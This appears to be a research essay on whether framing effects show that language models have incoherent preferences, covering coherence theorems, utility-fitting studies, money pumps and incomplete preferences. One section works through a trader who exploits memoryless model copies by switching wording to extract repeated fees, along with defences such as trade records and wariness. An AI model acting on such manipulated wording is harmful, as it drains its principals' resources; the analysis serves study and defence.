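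John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preferences like the diner's. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the gambles are otherwise identical. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs an ordinary gain. The theorem does not mention exploitation. As Thornley points out, money-pump arguments are needed to show that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited, and those arguments depend on assumptions about how agents trade.

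The axioms don't cover wording either, because the theory tacitly assumes description invariance. If the wording changes an agent's beliefs, its choice can change too without violating the axioms, as with the patient and her doctor.

### Present models and future agents

A researcher could use framing effects to argue that present models have no stable preferences or that future agents will not be coherent, but these two claims need different evidence.

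Framing effects in today's models are weak evidence about how future agents will behave. If the effects come from a bias, a defender of the coherence argument can expect developers to train it away because it makes models less useful. If they come from sound inference, an agent that maximised expected utility would show them too. It would be stronger evidence against the forecast that agents will become coherent if models kept reversing their choices as they became more capable, even when the change in wording gave them no relevant information.

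As for present models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, concluded that the large ones already have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with standard deviation σ, and looked for the values that best fitted the answers:

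P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the difference between the averages into a probability, which is 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as x's average rises further above the other. The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle like the diner's fell below 1%. Those models also picked their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

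Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used to fit them.

These findings are compatible with large framing effects, because the procedure does not compare positive and negative descriptions of the same outcome. Mazeika and colleagues' "framing" check changed the wording of the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" They also translated the outcomes into six other languages and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked them much as before, but a faithful translation of "200 people are saved" keeps the positive description.

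A model could therefore rank "200 of the 600 people live and the other 400 die" far above "400 of the 600 people die and the other 200 live" and still have no cycles in its preferences. Its utilities would be stable and predict its choices, but they would describe how it values sentences rather than outcomes. An experimenter could detect this by including both sentences and comparing their utilities. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) partly did this by including a prompt variant that reworded an option in which "100 individuals are saved".

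Averaging over wordings would hide the problem. Suppose a model chooses the sure programme 95% of the time when the prompt mentions lives saved and 5% of the time when it mentions deaths. The average is 50%, which under the formula would mean that the two programmes have equal utility.

Mazeika and colleagues average in this way over the order of the options. When models lacked a clear preference, they sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference in a test that doesn't allow "neither", and counting these answers as a 50–50 split between the outcomes made the utilities fit better. That interpretation is plausible because the letter means nothing, but it would be a poor one for a model that responded strongly to the word "die".

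### A trader who changes the wording

Suppose a model manages a clinic's contract for one of two treatments. As in the earlier example, the new treatment has an 85% survival rate, and the standard treatment's rate is equally likely to be 80% or 90%. Honest speakers describe the new treatment in terms of survival 83% of the time when it is better and 36% of the time when it is worse. The model values each percentage point of expected survival at one unit of money.

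The clinic starts with the standard treatment. A trader offers to swap the contracts as often as the model likes, for a fee of one unit each time. He says "85% survive" when the clinic has the standard treatment and "15% die" when it has the new one.

If the fee is one unit, the model should pay for the new treatment only if it is more than 60% sure that the new treatment is better. At exactly 60%, it expects 84% of patients to survive with the standard treatment and one percentage point more with the new one, which only covers the fee. By the same reasoning, it should pay to switch back only if it is less than 40% sure that the new treatment is better.

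The table compares a model that starts fresh with each offer to one that remembers what the trader has said. Each percentage is the probability that the new treatment is better.

| Trader's wording | Model that forgets | Total paid | Model that remembers | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "85% survive" | 70% | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| "15% die" | 21% | 2 | 38% | 2 |
| "85% survive" | 70% | 3 | 38% | 2 |
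| "15% die" | 21% | 4 | 38% | 2 |

The model that forgets the earlier wording keeps paying for as long as the trader continues. The model that remembers it combines the evidence from both wordings. "Survive" multiplies its odds by about 2.3 and "die" divides them by about 3.8, which leaves a probability of 38%, just low enough to justify switching back to the standard treatment. When the trader says "survive" again, the model learns nothing new, so it keeps that treatment and the cycle stops. It has lost two units because it acted on the first wording before it received contrary evidence from the second.

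The cycle also stops if the model wrongly treats each repetition as new evidence. The third offer would then raise its probability to only 59%, just below the level at which it would accept, and each further pair of wordings would lower the odds. An endless cycle would require the two wordings to cancel out almost exactly, and a sensible listener would have noticed long before then that the trader's wording depended on which contract she held.

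A suspicious model need not lose anything. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is a trader who will say whatever prompts a swap, and so will say "survive" whether the new treatment is better or worse. The overall probability of hearing "survive" is then 91.5% if the new treatment is better and 68% if it is worse. Hearing it raises the model's probability that the new treatment is better only to 57%, so the model refuses the first offer. With these figures, it refuses whenever it assigns more than about a 37% chance to the speaker being such a trader.

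*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) analyses a persuader much like this trader. In its theory, an advertiser chooses a slogan before learning the facts about a particular product. The advertiser would have chosen the same slogan whatever the facts were, so a customer who understood this would learn nothing about the product from it. Dütting and colleagues allow the slogan to change customers' beliefs anyway. They also used language models to search for effective slogans, so a trader would not have to find the right words himself.

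### When every trade meets a fresh copy

In the title of a post on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, Dalcy asks whether money-pump arguments are unrealistic because they assume agents without memory. The assumption is often realistic for language models. A company may start a new session for every offer, so each copy of the model sees only the clinic's current contract and the latest wording.

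The trader can then repeat the offers in the first two rows of the table indefinitely. One copy reads "85% survive" and pays for the new treatment, then the next reads "15% die" and pays to return to the standard one. After 100 offers, the clinic has the contract it began with and has paid 100 units.

Every copy has the same preferences, and if most speakers are honest, each draws a reasonable conclusion from what it can see. The clinic still falls victim to a money pump. Thornley makes a related point about agents that do not know which trades are coming or cannot predict their own later choices. If they follow a dominated strategy, the problem may be their knowledge or reasoning rather than their preferences.

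A developer could give every copy a record of past trades, or train the model to be wary of anyone who charges for swaps. Wariness works even without a record, because a wary copy refuses the first offer.

Training the model to ignore wording would also stop the losses, but the model would then miss the gains from responding to honest speakers. Suppose half the copies have the standard treatment and half have the new one. A copy that responds to wording gains about 0.67 units per offer on average with an honest speaker, after paying any fee, and loses one unit per offer with the trader. Responding therefore produces a net gain as long as traders make fewer than about 40% of the offers. Pressure to avoid exploitation could push developers towards models that respond to some speakers' wording and not to others', rather than towards description invariance.

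### Outcomes that include their own wording

A much simpler defense of frame-sensitive agents is to treat the same option under two descriptions as two different outcomes, but this would excuse anyone's conflicting preferences. A model could then prefer the new treatment described as saving lives to the standard treatment, and the standard treatment to the new treatment described as killing people, without any conflict. The diner could similarly say that mushroom pizza tastes different after one has given up onion.

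This is a familiar problem for coherence arguments. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects that we learn very little about an agent from knowing that it maximises some utility function. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

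AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the difficulty with a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped her, but she isn't worried, because she cares about the whole trip, not only where she ends up. An observer who doesn't know what she values can't tell whether she has lost anything. Yudkowsky likewise starts by assuming that his administrator cares only about saving lives, and derives consistency from that.

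The philosopher John Broome limits the trick in *Weighing Goods* (1991) by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, staying at home to visiting Rome, and climbing mountains to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains, but not if he has turned down Rome. His preferences are intransitive unless that is a good reason to distinguish two ways of staying at home.

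By this standard, a patient who wants only to survive has no reason to judge a treatment differently when it is described by how many patients die rather than how many survive. Wording is occasionally part of the goal, as when a hospital writes to a bereaved family, but rarely when a model is choosing between contracts.

The information-leakage account does not need the trick at all. If t is a treatment, s a possible state of the world and 'w' the wording that the patient hears, then the expected utility of t is:

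EU(t | 'w') = the sum, over every s, of P(s | 'w') × u(the outcome of t in s)

The wording affects her probabilities but not her utilities, so her choice can reverse while her preferences over outcomes stay the same. Someone who sees only her choices might conclude that her preferences had changed.

Dütting and colleagues cite an experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues in which people played a prisoner's dilemma differently when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who wants to cooperate with cooperators and avoid being exploited could reasonably play differently under the two names, without any change in her preferences, if the name changed what she expected her partner to do.

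However, a defender who may attribute any belief that fits the choice can excuse any choice, as can one who may redescribe outcomes freely. The leakage account's double requirement guards against this. For example, it does not excuse a patient who reverses her choice when the wording changes, although she knows that a hospital form fixed the wording. Someone who counted the wording as part of the outcome could excuse her.

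### Options that an agent does not rank

Another defence of frame-sensitivity works even when the wording carries no information. It drops completeness, the axiom that an agent must either rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason to require this of a rational person. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which she would not buy it.

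Their numerical example scores options on two attributes, here called survival and comfort. Suppose a patient thinks a point of survival is worth between two and three points of comfort, but has no more exact view. The table gives the total value of four options, in points of comfort, at each end of her range. The last option is an addition to their example.

| Scores (survival, comfort) | Value if survival counts double | Value if survival counts triple |
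|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 15 | 20 |
| (4, 6) | 14 | 18 |
| (4, 7.5) | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| (4, 7.6) | 15.6 | 19.6 |

She should prefer (5, 5) to (4, 6), because it is better across the whole range. Her values don't rank (5, 5) against (4, 7.5), since each is better at one end.

She isn't indifferent between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), because if she were, the smallest improvement to either would settle her choice, and improving (4, 7.5) to (4, 7.6) doesn't. So if one description draws her attention to survival and she takes (5, 5), while another draws her attention to comfort and she takes (4, 7.5), neither choice is worse than the alternative by her own values. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a framing effect is no evidence of irrationality.

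A trader could still try to profit from her. Suppose she loses 0.1 points of comfort with each swap. When he talks about comfort, she trades (5, 5) for (4, 7.4). When he then talks about survival, she trades that for (5, 4.8). She has no preference against either swap, but she ends up with 0.2 points less comfort and the same survival score as when she started.

Thornley discusses a money pump of this form, which he credits to Ruth Chang, and blocks it with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. The patient gave up (5, 5), so under this policy she refuses (5, 4.8) and keeps (4, 7.4). Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she did not prefer (5, 4.8) to (4, 7.4). Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. He also shows that an agent following it never has to act against its preferences,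 provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

If he is right, advanced agents don't need complete preferences to avoid exploitation, and agents without complete preferences can't be described as maximising expected utility. This is a more serious problem for the coherence argument than any framing experiment on present models. But the policy requires an agent to know what it has turned down, so fresh copies without a record of past trades could still be exploited.

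The same distinction weakens the claim that large models have complete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and an even split between two options as indifference. But their formula can also fit an agent that doesn't rank the two options, by giving both utilities a large standard deviation. If one option's average utility is 0.2 higher and both standard deviations are 0.1, the formula predicts that the model will choose the better option 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 53%, so a small improvement hardly changes the choice, as we would expect if the model had gaps in its preferences.

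Incomplete preferences are only a partial defence of frame-sensitivity. They allow a choice to depend on the frame, but they do not explain why most people choose the sure programme after reading "saved" and the gamble after reading "die". The defence also does not cover judgements of fact, such as whether beef is leaner than average. Someone who answers that question differently after reading "85% lean" and "15% fat" needs another defence, such as information leakage.

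### Bermúdez on seeing a choice in two ways

Values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could leave France to fight the Nazis or stay at home to support his mother. He accepted both duties and had no principle for deciding between them.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that framing effects can be rational, even for someone who knows that two frames describe the same act. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander of myth, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that obeying Artemis is murdering his daughter. According to Bermúdez, a rational person facing such a conflict looks at it from each point of view and critically compares them. Responding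 differently to the two frames can be part of doing this well.

A defender of invariance can reply that Agamemnon has two conflicting reasons, not two conflicting preferences, and that the requirements of rationality apply to the ranking he reaches after weighing them. If he never reaches a ranking, he looks much like an agent with incomplete preferences. McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to Bermúdez but say much more work is needed to show that any particular framing effect reflects this kind of flexibility. They add that Bermúdez applies his account to self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple risky choices such as the disease problem.

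His account also does little to defend the models in most framing experiments. A model that receives one description and goes along with it may never have considered the other, so it hasn't shown the flexibility of someone who considers a choice from both sides. Better evidence of flexibility would be a model that, after reading only "400 people will die", noted without prompting that 200 would live and explained how each description bore on its choice.

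### What to rule out before reporting incoherence

A reversal between frames is evidence of incoherent preferences only to the extent that a study has excluded other explanations.

| Other explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The wording reveals something about the options | Say that a form fixed the wording, and ask what the model believes about each option |
| The frames differ in literal meaning | Describe every outcome in full in both frames |
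| The model does not rank the options | Improve one option slightly and see whether its choices change |
| The model's answers are unstable | Repeat each question and add plain paraphrases |
| The model favours a letter or position | Swap the options and report each order separately |
| The model has forgotten earlier trades | Run the trades with and without a record of them |

Unstable answers are a common problem. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that scores for how well a model matches a culture's values vary greatly with the format and phrasing of the questions. If a model's answers vary that much when only the layout changes, a difference between its answers to the "survive" and "die" wordings may have little to do with either word.

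A study should also establish whose preferences it is measuring. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. This is a serious fault in an agent that shops for a user, but the inconsistency is in the model's beliefs about the user's preferences, not in the model's own preferences.

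A study also cannot assume that a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports orderly utilities but also a gap between them and the models' behaviour. A model's behaviour might therefore stay the same across frames when its utilities change, or change when they are stable.

A trading experiment would test behaviour directly. The experimenter would give the model a full record of its trades, tell it that a form set the wording of every offer, and ask before each swap what survival rate it expected from each treatment. If its estimates stayed the same and it still paid to swap the contracts back and forth, neither leaked information nor a lack of memory could explain its losses. Incomplete preferences could not excuse them either, because the record would show the model that it was paying to get back something it had already given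 up.
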